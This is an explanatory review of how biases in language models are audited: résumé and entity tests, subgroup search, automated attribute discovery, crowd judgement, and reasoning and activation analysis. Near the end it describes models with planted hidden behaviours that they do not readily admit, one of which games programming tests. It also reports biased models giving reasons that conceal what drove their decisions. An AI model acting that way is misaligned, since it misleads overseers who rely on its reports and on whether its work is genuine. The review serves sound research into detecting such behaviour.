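Details in a résumé can reveal an applicant's background even after names and pronouns are removed. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They collected 100 job advertisements and had a model write one suitable résumé for each, without a name. They then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian women or men. For example, a man's résumé might list a robotics club, and an Indian woman's might list classical dance. They made five variations of each résumé for each of the eight groups, which came to 4,100 résumés including the originals.

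Models could easily identify the applicants' intended ethnicity and gender. They scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, where 1 is perfect. People did just as well, scoring 1.00 and 0.96. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, the applicants' languages were enough to identify ethnicity, but identifying gender took a combination of clues. The gender score was 0.474 with languages only and rose to 0.774 when activities were added, then to 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. Each detail is a weak proxy on its own, but together they identified gender nearly as well as a name would.

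Eighteen models judged the résumés in two ways. In the first, a model chose between a résumé with the added details and the original without them. Each pair appeared in both orders, in case the model preferred whichever came first. In the second, the model scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group included a top scorer for the job. In both, the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Chinese men most often ranked first. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. Asking models to explain their decisions slightly increased the gap on average.

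Tan and colleagues call the details irrelevant to the jobs, but some could reasonably count in an applicant's favour, such as a robotics club for an engineer. Still, job relevance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, although none of the advertisements required a particular language. The details were deliberately stereotypical, so real anonymised résumés would probably produce smaller differences.

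### Politicians, countries and companies

The same design works for attributes other than an applicant's identity. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran what they describe as the largest bias audit to date, with 1.9 billion data points. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of several tasks, leaving a gap in each sentence for a name. Each sentence gave enough information to determine the right answer. For example, one said that a country's funding claims collapsed when partners checked them, so the right answer was that the claims were not credible, whether the country was Sweden or Algeria. The researchers filled the gaps with the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, then tested 16 models on the sentences in three languages with four kinds of prompt.

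For a name *e* in a sentence *t*, the model gives each possible answer *k* a probability *P*. The researchers gave each answer a weight *w*, positive for favourable answers and negative for unfavourable ones, and calculated

*s*(*e*, *t*) = Σ *w*(*k*) × *P*(*k* | *e*, *t*)

δ(*e*, *t*) = (*s*(*e*, *t*) − μ(*t*)) / σ(*t*)

where μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the average and standard deviation of *s* over all the names in that sentence. A name's bias score is its average δ over all the sentences. A positive score means that the name leads to more favourable answers than the average name.

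Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Western countries averaged +0.277, and countries in the Global South averaged −0.053. Politicians of the left and centre scored +0.040, those of the right scored −0.052, and women scored higher than men. Prompts in Russian or Chinese produced smaller differences than prompts in English, but in the same direction.

A model may respond differently to invented sentences than to real ones, so Elbouanani and colleagues also inserted names into real news articles, social media posts, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For one large Llama model in English, scores from the real and invented text correlated at 0.88 to 0.95, which is good evidence that the invented sentences show which names a model favours.

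The scores are less informative about how much harm the bias does. Dividing by σ(*t*) gives every sentence the same spread of scores, whether changing the name shifts the model's probabilities by 20 percentage points or by a tiny fraction of one. A high average score shows that a model consistently ranks a name above others, but it doesn't show how often that ranking leads to a wrong answer. The researchers conclude that larger models are more biased because their scores average 0.105 in either direction, compared with 0.076 for smaller models. The difference could also mean that larger models rank the names more consistently. The share of answers that change with the name would be more useful for deciding whether to use a model. The audit also covered only models with public weights, which excludes GPT and Gemini.

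### Why studies disagree on direction

Matched-input studies often contradict each other about which group a model favours, partly because researchers ask the models for different things. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models 120 résumés with different names or pronouns and asked three questions about them. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and almost all rated women as better qualified, but most offered women less pay. A study of hiring alone would therefore have reported the opposite bias from a study of salaries alone.

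The prompt also affects the results. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 wordings of the same request, and another in which adding realistic details to the prompt produced a bias in favour of Black and female candidates. In Gerszberg and colleagues' tests, asking for an explanation made models 15 to 40% less likely to hire anyone. A change in the overall hiring rate can alter the measured gap between groups even if the model's underlying bias stays the same, because the largest possible gap is smaller when a model accepts or rejects nearly everyone.

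Researchers also signal identity in different ways, and stronger cues can produce larger gaps. For two of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested, the difference in pay was about twice as large when a gender-neutral name came with pronouns as when the name itself indicated gender. Names are an especially ambiguous sign of race because they also suggest education, income and citizenship. A model that gives a lower rating to someone named Lakisha may be responding to race, an assumption about her parents' income, or both. The number of tokens in a name can also affect the result.

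Using many names reduces the risk that one unusual name skews the result, and Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each group. But this does not separate the effects of race and class if most of the names for one group suggest lower incomes. To separate them, researchers have to choose names that people associate with similar levels of education and income, or state the applicant's background in another way. The distinction may matter less to an employer, since applicants with those names would lose out either way.

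Models differ, and developers keep changing them. Anzenberg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant differences by race or gender for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3, while Keita and colleagues found a gender gap in GPT-3.5's salary estimates. Both findings can be correct because the studies used different tasks and résumés. An employer therefore learns little from a general finding about "AI in hiring" and would do better to test the exact model and prompt on its own applications, and again after each update.

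### What a null result permits

When a test finds no significant gap, the confidence interval shows which gaps the auditor can rule out, as in two of Keita and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o-mini. In the first, with eight résumés, male names and pronouns raised the estimated salary by $63, with an interval from −$563 to +$729. In the second, with 300 résumés and the model in the recruiter role, they lowered it by $329, with an interval from −$690 to +$20. Neither result is statistically significant, but the first is compatible with a sizeable advantage for either sex, while the second makes an advantage for men of more than about $20 unlikely. The other three models in the second experiment gave men an advantage of $911 to $1,208.

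An auditor who finds no discordant pairs should be similarly careful. If none of 300 pairs is discordant, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same calculation that gives the number of documents an auditor must read to find a rare property. It is best to decide before the test how large a gap would matter, and then use enough pairs to detect it.

An average of zero can also hide biases that cancel out. In Elbouanani and colleagues' audit, Israel had an average score of +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on a fourth, which was about violations of international law. The average over all four is almost exactly zero, although the model's answers clearly depended on the name. A hiring model could likewise favour men for engineering and women for nursing, and an auditor who pooled the jobs might find no gap. Testing each occupation separately would reveal both biases, but each occupation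 would need hundreds of pairs. With many tests, the auditor must also allow for false alarms. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary tests for each role, of which about 28 would have appeared significant by chance, so they used a stricter threshold.

A careful auditor might therefore report that, for this version of the model, this prompt and these applications, changing the name probably alters the interview rate by less than one percentage point on average. That would be useful to an employer with similar applications, but it would not cover more realistic prompts, which can bring out biases that simple ones do not, or attributes the auditor never varied, such as dialect.

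## Searching for biases nobody suspected

A matched-input test can find only the biases that someone thought to test for. Auditors usually test sex and race, but a model might respond to a combination of attributes, or to something as ordinary as how formally an applicant writes. Nobody can test every possibility by hand. Software can search for the groups that a model treats worst, and a language model can suggest attributes to vary. Large numbers of people can also report what they notice, although they often disagree about what matters.

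### How many groups there are

Suppose an auditor has a table of loan decisions with ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether the applicant is female, rents a home or has a degree. The definition of a group can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the fact. With three options for each of ten facts, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible definitions. A computer can check that many in a moment, but every additional fact triples the number:

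| Yes-or-no attributes | Group definitions | Time to check at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | less than a second |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1 hour |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6.5 years |
| 40 | 12 quintillion | 385,000 years |

Checking each attribute separately is much quicker, but it can miss severe discrimination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a model that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, these are the acceptance rates:

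| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The totals look fair, much as General Motors' hiring did to the judges in 1976. The problem also arises by accident. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues trained models on four real datasets, including one about which law graduates pass the bar exam, using a method that makes false positive rates roughly equal for each attribute taken alone. The models often still treated people with different combinations of attributes unequally.

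Testing thousands of groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 59,049 tests of a perfectly fair model would give about 2,950 significant results by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The auditor then needs only about four times as many people in each group to detect a gap of the same size.

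Small groups are a bigger problem. A group defined by all ten attributes contains, on average, one person in 1,024. Even with 100,000 applicants, the auditor would have only about 98 people in such a group, too few to detect anything but a large gap.

### Why no search can promise to find the worst group

Kearns and colleagues score the unfairness of a group by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. Black women in the example score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size stops auditors from pursuing chance differences in tiny groups, but it makes small minorities easy to overlook. If a model accepts half of all applicants but rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of them, that group scores only 0.005.

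The auditor also has to limit which groups to check. Any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misjudged, and a search through all possible sets would always find that one. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define, such as people who share a combination of attributes or people for whom a weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold.

They then prove that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem, in this case predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example, the rule "reject Black women and accept everyone else" predicts 75% of the decisions correctly. When a model accepts half of all applicants, the accuracy of such a rule is 50% plus twice the group's unfairness score. The group with the highest score therefore gives the most accurate rule, and any rule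 that is more accurate than guessing identifies a group that the model treats differently.

Finding a good rule when none fits the data perfectly is called agnostic learning. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this for every dataset, even when the rules are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of attributes. If the researchers are right, no efficient audit is guaranteed to find an unfairly treated group in every dataset.

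Auditing can be hard even when the data follows a simple pattern, though real data might still be easier than the worst case. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) examines data in which every attribute follows a bell curve and each group consists of people whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold. If the threshold can take any value, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, or even tell whether an unfairly treated group exists. This assumes that "learning with errors", a problem used in cryptography, is hard to solve.

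Hsu and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm for a narrower case, in which the threshold puts half the population in every group. It comes within any fixed margin of the worst group's score, but smaller margins take much longer. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) showed that little improvement is possible under the same kind of assumption: no efficient algorithm can guarantee a margin that shrinks appreciably faster than 1/√(log *d*), where *d* is the number of attributes.

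These theorems rule out a guarantee of success, but a search can still succeed. Kearns and colleagues audited a model that predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. They used ordinary linear regression to look for groups the model treated badly, in records with 18 protected attributes that mostly concerned race. When regression finds a group, the auditor can confirm by counting that the model treats it unfairly.

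They also used the search during training. In each round, the program found the group with the worst false positive rate and penalised the model for it. The most accurate model had an error rate of about 12% and an unfairness score of 0.025. Removing the measured unfairness entirely raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime. These figures come from the training records, so they don't show how the models would treat new communities.

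A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Hsu and colleagues point out that regression is not guaranteed to find such a group. More sophisticated optimisation software can also wrongly report that none exists, because it takes shortcuts to save time. An auditor who considers a few attributes especially important should therefore check every combination of them, and use regression or a similar method for the rest.

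### Having a model propose the attributes

All of these methods need a table that lists the attributes. A loan application written as a letter has no column for tone, so someone has to think of tone before anyone can test it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave this job to a language model and automated the tests that follow. They wanted biases that a model does not mention in the reasoning it writes before its answer. Their pipeline has six steps:

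1. Software groups the inputs, such as résumés, into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 texts and lists attributes that might sway a biased person. It does not see any decisions by the model under test. For each attribute, it writes one instruction for adding it and another for removing it.
3. A second model follows the instructions to produce two versions of each input. A third model rates a sample of the pairs, and the pipeline discards the attribute if more than a quarter of them differ in some other way that could affect the decision.
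4. The model under test answers a sample of the original inputs. If it cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the pipeline drops that attribute.
5. The model under test then judges the paired versions, starting with about 200 pairs and adding more in stages. After each stage, the pipeline applies McNemar's test to the discordant pairs. It stops early if the evidence is already overwhelming, or if the attribute has less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance.
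6. The pipeline drops any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of the discordant pairs, and reports those that remain and are significant.

The fifth step has two safeguards against false alarms. If the pipeline tests 80 attributes and none has an effect, a 5% threshold would still produce about four false findings, so it applies a Bonferroni correction and requires a *p*-value below about 0.0006. Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold is stricter in the early stages, when there is less data. Stopping early reduced the total cost by about a third.

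Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models and three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a technology job, approving loans and admitting students to a university. The hiring task used 1,336 résumés, the loan task used 2,500 invented applications, and the admissions task used 1,500. Across the three tasks, o3 proposed 647 attributes. Removing duplicates and attributes with badly made pairs left 321.

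### What the pipeline found

The pipeline reported 52 biases, but many were the same bias tested in several ways. Sex, for example, appeared in the hiring task as six attributes, some based on pronouns and others on first names. Of the seven models, five favoured women in hiring, five in lending, and three in admissions. Some models in each task favoured applicants from racial or ethnic minorities. No reported bias favoured men or a racial majority.

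Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, though they have no direct evidence for this. The direction of the bias may also depend on what the model is asked. In Gerszberg and colleagues' tests, models were more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less pay.

The more unusual findings show what the automated search adds:

| Task | Version that the model favoured | Model | Gap in approvals |
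|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Applicant speaks Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Flawless English, not frequent errors | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| Loans | Flawless English, not frequent errors | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 points |
| Loans | Flawless English, not frequent errors | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 points |
| Loans | Formal writing, not casual | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points |
| Loans | Formal writing, not casual | Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 points |
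| Loans | Applicant has a minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |

The job description didn't ask for Spanish, and a conventional audit of race and sex would not have tested how formally people write. In the last row, the versions were meant to differ only by a single sentence about religion. In one pair, the applicant's finances were identical, but Claude treated the debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision changed.

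Only 35 of the 52 biases have a published 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but the published intervals are too wide because their formula is meant for two independent groups and ignores the pairing. For the religion result, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, while the *p*-value from the paired test implies roughly 2.2 to 5.2. The correction for multiple tests applied separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so on average at most about one combination should contain a false alarm.

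### Weaknesses of the automated search

The search can find only biases that o3 proposes, and o3 has blind spots. It read 30 texts per task, with instructions to look for things like protected attributes. A model trained on much the same web text as the tested models might also overlook the same things.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the pipeline could detect hidden biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour certain loan applicants, and the pipeline found 34 of 40 such biases. This shows that the testing works. But because they chose the biases from attributes that the pipeline had already proposed, the result doesn't measure how often the proposals leave out something important.

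Repeating the search helps somewhat, because a single run can miss a bias. Over five runs of the loan task with one model, the pipeline found a bias about sex every time, biases about English and formality four times, and a bias about minority ethnicity twice. An auditor can also add attributes suggested by loan officers or by applicants who feel a lender treated them unfairly.

A second weakness is that the paired versions can differ in more than one way. The quality check discarded 42% of the attributes it examined, including résumé length, because the longer résumés also described more achievements. It also discarded age, because the "older" applicants had more experience in every pair it sampled. That test of age bias was therefore never run, although age discrimination is a serious concern in hiring.

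Some imperfect pairs passed the check. In one loan application, the casual version asks for money to "take a nice vacation" and have some great times, while the formal version mentions a much-needed holiday for the applicant's family. A lender might reasonably see these as different purposes, so tone may not explain the whole gap.

The Spanish result is also hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues tried adding French, German, Mandarin or Spanish to the résumés, and Spanish had the largest effect in three of four models. They suggest that the models may be responding to ethnicity as well as language skills. But each test used only 200 pairs, none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and QwQ, the model with the original bias, was not among the four.

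The reported biases are small, averaging 3.4 points, though a gap of 3 points would still change the outcome for about 30 of every 1,000 applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues regard this average as a lower bound, because the strict thresholds exclude borderline cases. But strict thresholds can also inflate the estimates. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the pipeline can reliably detect only gaps of about 4 to 5 points or more, so smaller biases tend to pass when chance has exaggerated them.

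An attribute missing from the results may still have had an effect. The researchers rewrote the pairs for nine hiring attributes three times and tested one model on all of them. Willingness to relocate, which they had labelled non-significant, raised acceptance by 2.2 to 3.1 points, at least as much as each of the four attributes they had labelled significant.

The pipeline deliberately drops attributes that a model openly cites, so it also leaves out some of the largest effects. Living near the workplace raised one model's acceptance rate by 20 points, and in another test, good English raised the hiring rate by 21.5 points. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions largely because it discussed applicants' backgrounds freely. Anyone looking for open as well as hidden biases should therefore also read the list of dropped attributes.

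The study cost about $5,000, or $97 per reported bias. At that price, a company can afford to repeat the search whenever it changes its model and to have people review the results.

### Asking large numbers of people

People who use a system sometimes notice biases that professional auditors miss. In 2020, Twitter users posted examples in which the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Others tried their own pictures and compared results. User-led audits like this one involve people from many backgrounds, who may think of different tests. The users can also pool cases that would mean little individually.

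The following year, Twitter held a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding biases. The winning entry showed that the cropping software preferred faces edited to look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Bounties give people a reason to investigate systematically, but the company usually decides which system they may examine and what counts as a bias. Neither method gives a reliable estimate of how common a bias is, because people tend to share the most striking examples.

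*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), by Alexander, Li and colleagues, combines a machine search with crowd judgement. It searches for new situations in which race, gender identity and political ideology matter, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues searched for new attributes in three kinds of decision.

To avoid relying on anyone's idea of where bias occurs, Alexander and colleagues took 268 everyday activities from the official American Time Use Survey and paired each with the three attributes, making 804 combinations. For each combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The same model then played 20 invented people from each group and chose for each of them. They measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of choosing one option.

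The search found 506 cases, covering all 17 of the survey's main categories. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In nearly half the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice. These biases in how a model portrays people matter when an AI agent acts for a user or when researchers use models to simulate a population.

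The figure of 506 doesn't show how common such biases are, because the researchers were looking for them. They discarded situations with small gaps and let GPT-5.4 rewrite an unsuccessful one up to three times. They also used a 5% threshold with no correction for repeated attempts. With four chances each, up to about 150 of the 804 combinations could have passed even if the model had no biases.

Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, ranked the groups in the same order as GPT-5.4 in more than 92% of the 306 cases they repeated, so it is unlikely that most of the cases were random variation in GPT-5.4's answers. But all three models played the same invented people. If the 20 non-binary characters happened to have unusually private personalities, all three would show the resulting gap.

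### What the crowd chose

Alexander and colleagues then recruited 500 American adults to help decide which biases deserved attention. Each participant saw pairs of cases from a balanced set of 306 and chose the one that should have priority for review. The participants made 8,010 choices, so each case appeared about 52 times. The researchers combined the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case *i* a score *s* so that

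*P*(*i* chosen over *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

When different participants saw the same pair, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The combined ranking was more informative, placing 70 cases clearly above or below average (36 above and 34 below), compared with about 17 when the choices were randomly shuffled. A company that asked only a few people which biases to investigate would therefore get almost arbitrary answers.

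Participants prioritized cases with serious consequences and cases where everyone in a group behaved identically. A larger gap between groups raised a case's priority only for political ideology, and the effect was modest. The activity's category explained 6.4% of the variation in priority, so an auditor who examined only health or employment would miss many of the cases people cared about.

In the first phase, participants also explained their choices in writing. Some dismissed a bias because it matched their own stereotypes, which is a problem with relying on the crowd. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that the AI had made women seem scared of anyone at the door, while another thought the behaviour fitted women well. A third doubted a result in which men called a child's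 caregiver more often than women did, because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".

A crowd can raise concerns that an auditor would not have thought of, but it can also give a low rank to a stereotype that most people find believable. Gender identity cases had the lowest priority overall, and the case in which every non-binary character made their own name tag ranked 276th out of 306. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping a record of disagreements and including people from the groups concerned.

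## Reading the model's reasoning and internal state

Matched-input tests and automated searches rely mainly on a model's answers, but an auditor can also examine how the model reaches them. Many models write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer, and anyone who has the weights can read the activations. The written reasoning often omits the attribute that changed the decision. Auditors can use activations to detect whether a model is tracking race or sex, and can alter them to test whether this affects its decisions. So far, these activation methods have worked best when the auditor already had an attribute in mind.

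### What the written reasoning leaves out

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers, under names that suggested Black or white women or men. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The instructions seemed to work when the prompt was bare, with interview rates for Black and white applicants differing by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gaps reached 12 points. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

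The models consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after phrases praising diversity were removed from the first company description, which came from Meta. Those phrases might otherwise have explained the direction of the gaps. A description of the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking for reasoning also changed the result. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who asks for reasoning in order to read it may therefore be testing different behaviour from what users will get.

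Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of significantly biased models for words about race and gender, and had GPT-4o review it as well. Neither check found a case where a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them. Given that sample size, the true rate of acknowledgment in such cases is probably below 5%.

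In one pair, the same résumé, describing about 20 years of technical work in the military, appeared under two names. For Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. For Todd Baker, it treated the military background and the lack of experience at a modern technology company as reasons to reject him. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so a reader would have to see both to suspect a problem. The automated search for unsuspected biases relied on the same kind of comparison.

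The reasoning sometimes exposes a bias. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) describes a pair of inputs to which Qwen3-32B gave the same answer without reasoning but different answers with it, and the reasoning was openly gender-biased. Overall, reasoning created about five times as many biased pairs as it resolved. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three annotators read 257 chains of thought and found that explicitly biased statements were only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers. The reasoning was about equally coherent whatever the answer. So although an openly biased chain of thought is good evidence of bias, finding no biased statements in one is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

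### Finding race and sex in the activations

At each layer of a model, the activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction in this space that separates two groups. For race, they took an existing set of invented scenarios and averaged the activations separately for the white-associated and Black-associated versions. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation so that the most variable entries would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction *u*. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

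The next step was to remove the difference along that direction while the model read a résumé. For an activation *v*, the edited version is

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction and *b* is halfway between the two groups' averages. Suppose the averages are 1 and 3, so *b* is 2. An activation at 1.2 moves up to 2, and one at 2.9 moves down to 2, while everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every token and in every layer.

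Gaps in interview rates fell to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them, even though the directions came from short invented scenarios and the test used real résumés with company descriptions. The edit also helped to identify the cause of a bias. In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni network. Models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those of Georgetown and Emory. The college could also signal prestige or region, so the models' answers alone couldn't show whether race caused the gap. But the edit for race, which came from different texts, greatly reduced the gap, so the models were probably responding at least partly to race.

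The edit had some cost. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the average share of candidates accepted when the prompt included company details:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
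| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this seems to explain less of the change in the last model. Closing its 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group to the other's level would lift the average by only 6 points, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient. A cruder version of the method, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, severely impaired the Gemma 3 models.

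The main limitation for an auditor is that someone must first name the attribute and supply labelled examples of two groups. The researchers also tried to predict from the activations which models would become biased in realistic settings. They saw a suggestive pattern but did not trust it, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to list what a model's activations represent without naming an attribute in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a dictionary that often has more than 10,000. It is called sparse because nearly all the features are zero at any one token. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the passages where it is strongest and have a language model describe what they share.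 The description depends on which passages they collect. For example, one feature labelled as vehicle maintenance turned out to respond to heart valve replacement in hospital notes.

Steering tests whether a direction or feature affects what the model does. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running and compares the output with the output without the change. If strengthening a feature for Black patients changes a medical judgement, the feature is a cause of that judgement and not just correlated with it. The researcher has to choose the multiple carefully, because too large a multiple produces incoherent text.

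In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used both methods on biases that nobody had planted. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to pregnancy-related high blood pressure, which is more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

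They then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 hospital notes and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models also had to explain their judgements, and none of the explanations mentioned race.

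These numbers show a strong association, but they don't measure how differently the models would treat real Black and white patients. Steering can activate a feature much more strongly than a word in a medical note would. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it may suggest violence directly as well as through race.

Removing the feature gave mixed results. When the smaller model wrote imaginary cases of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. But Ahsan and Wallace found that removal was not a reliable remedy on more realistic tasks with patients' notes.

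### Hunting for planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of a model's natural biases, so it is hard to tell how many an auditor missed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by planting behaviours in models and checking whether an investigator could find them. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, and none readily reveals its behaviour when asked. Some behaviours are biases in the sense used here, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. Others, such as flattering every user, are not, because they aren't tied to any attribute.

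The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for every combination of model and tool. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
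| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages that the target writes as if it were the user, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixed openings for the target's answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the successful versions, an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts at once and the investigator received all the results. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than chat.

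White-box tools did less well. On the group of models easiest to audit, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the half of the models that disclosed less under questioning, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. The best white-box tools were one form of steering and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but more in some cases. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With the best prompt-generating tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

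Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, often because the investigator didn't use it. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the investigator never tried the tool. Noisy tools also wasted its time. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued those instead of asking questions that would have worked.

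Even relevant evidence needed interpretation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code because it had no reason to connect the format with cheating. A human auditor who sees a feature for "incarceration" in medical notes has the same difficulty, because the feature doesn't show which decisions it affects.

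Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor would still have to find out which one is true. Even with that allowance, the investigator succeeded in only 58% of runs. The investigator was Haiku, a small model, and a stronger model might use the same tools better.

### Planted biases in medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, ran a similar audit with demographic biases. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to choose a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients, largely regardless of the clinical evidence. The training examples contained only answers, so any reasoning the models wrote afterwards reflected how the original model tended to reason. The bias was strong enough to audit in 163 versions.

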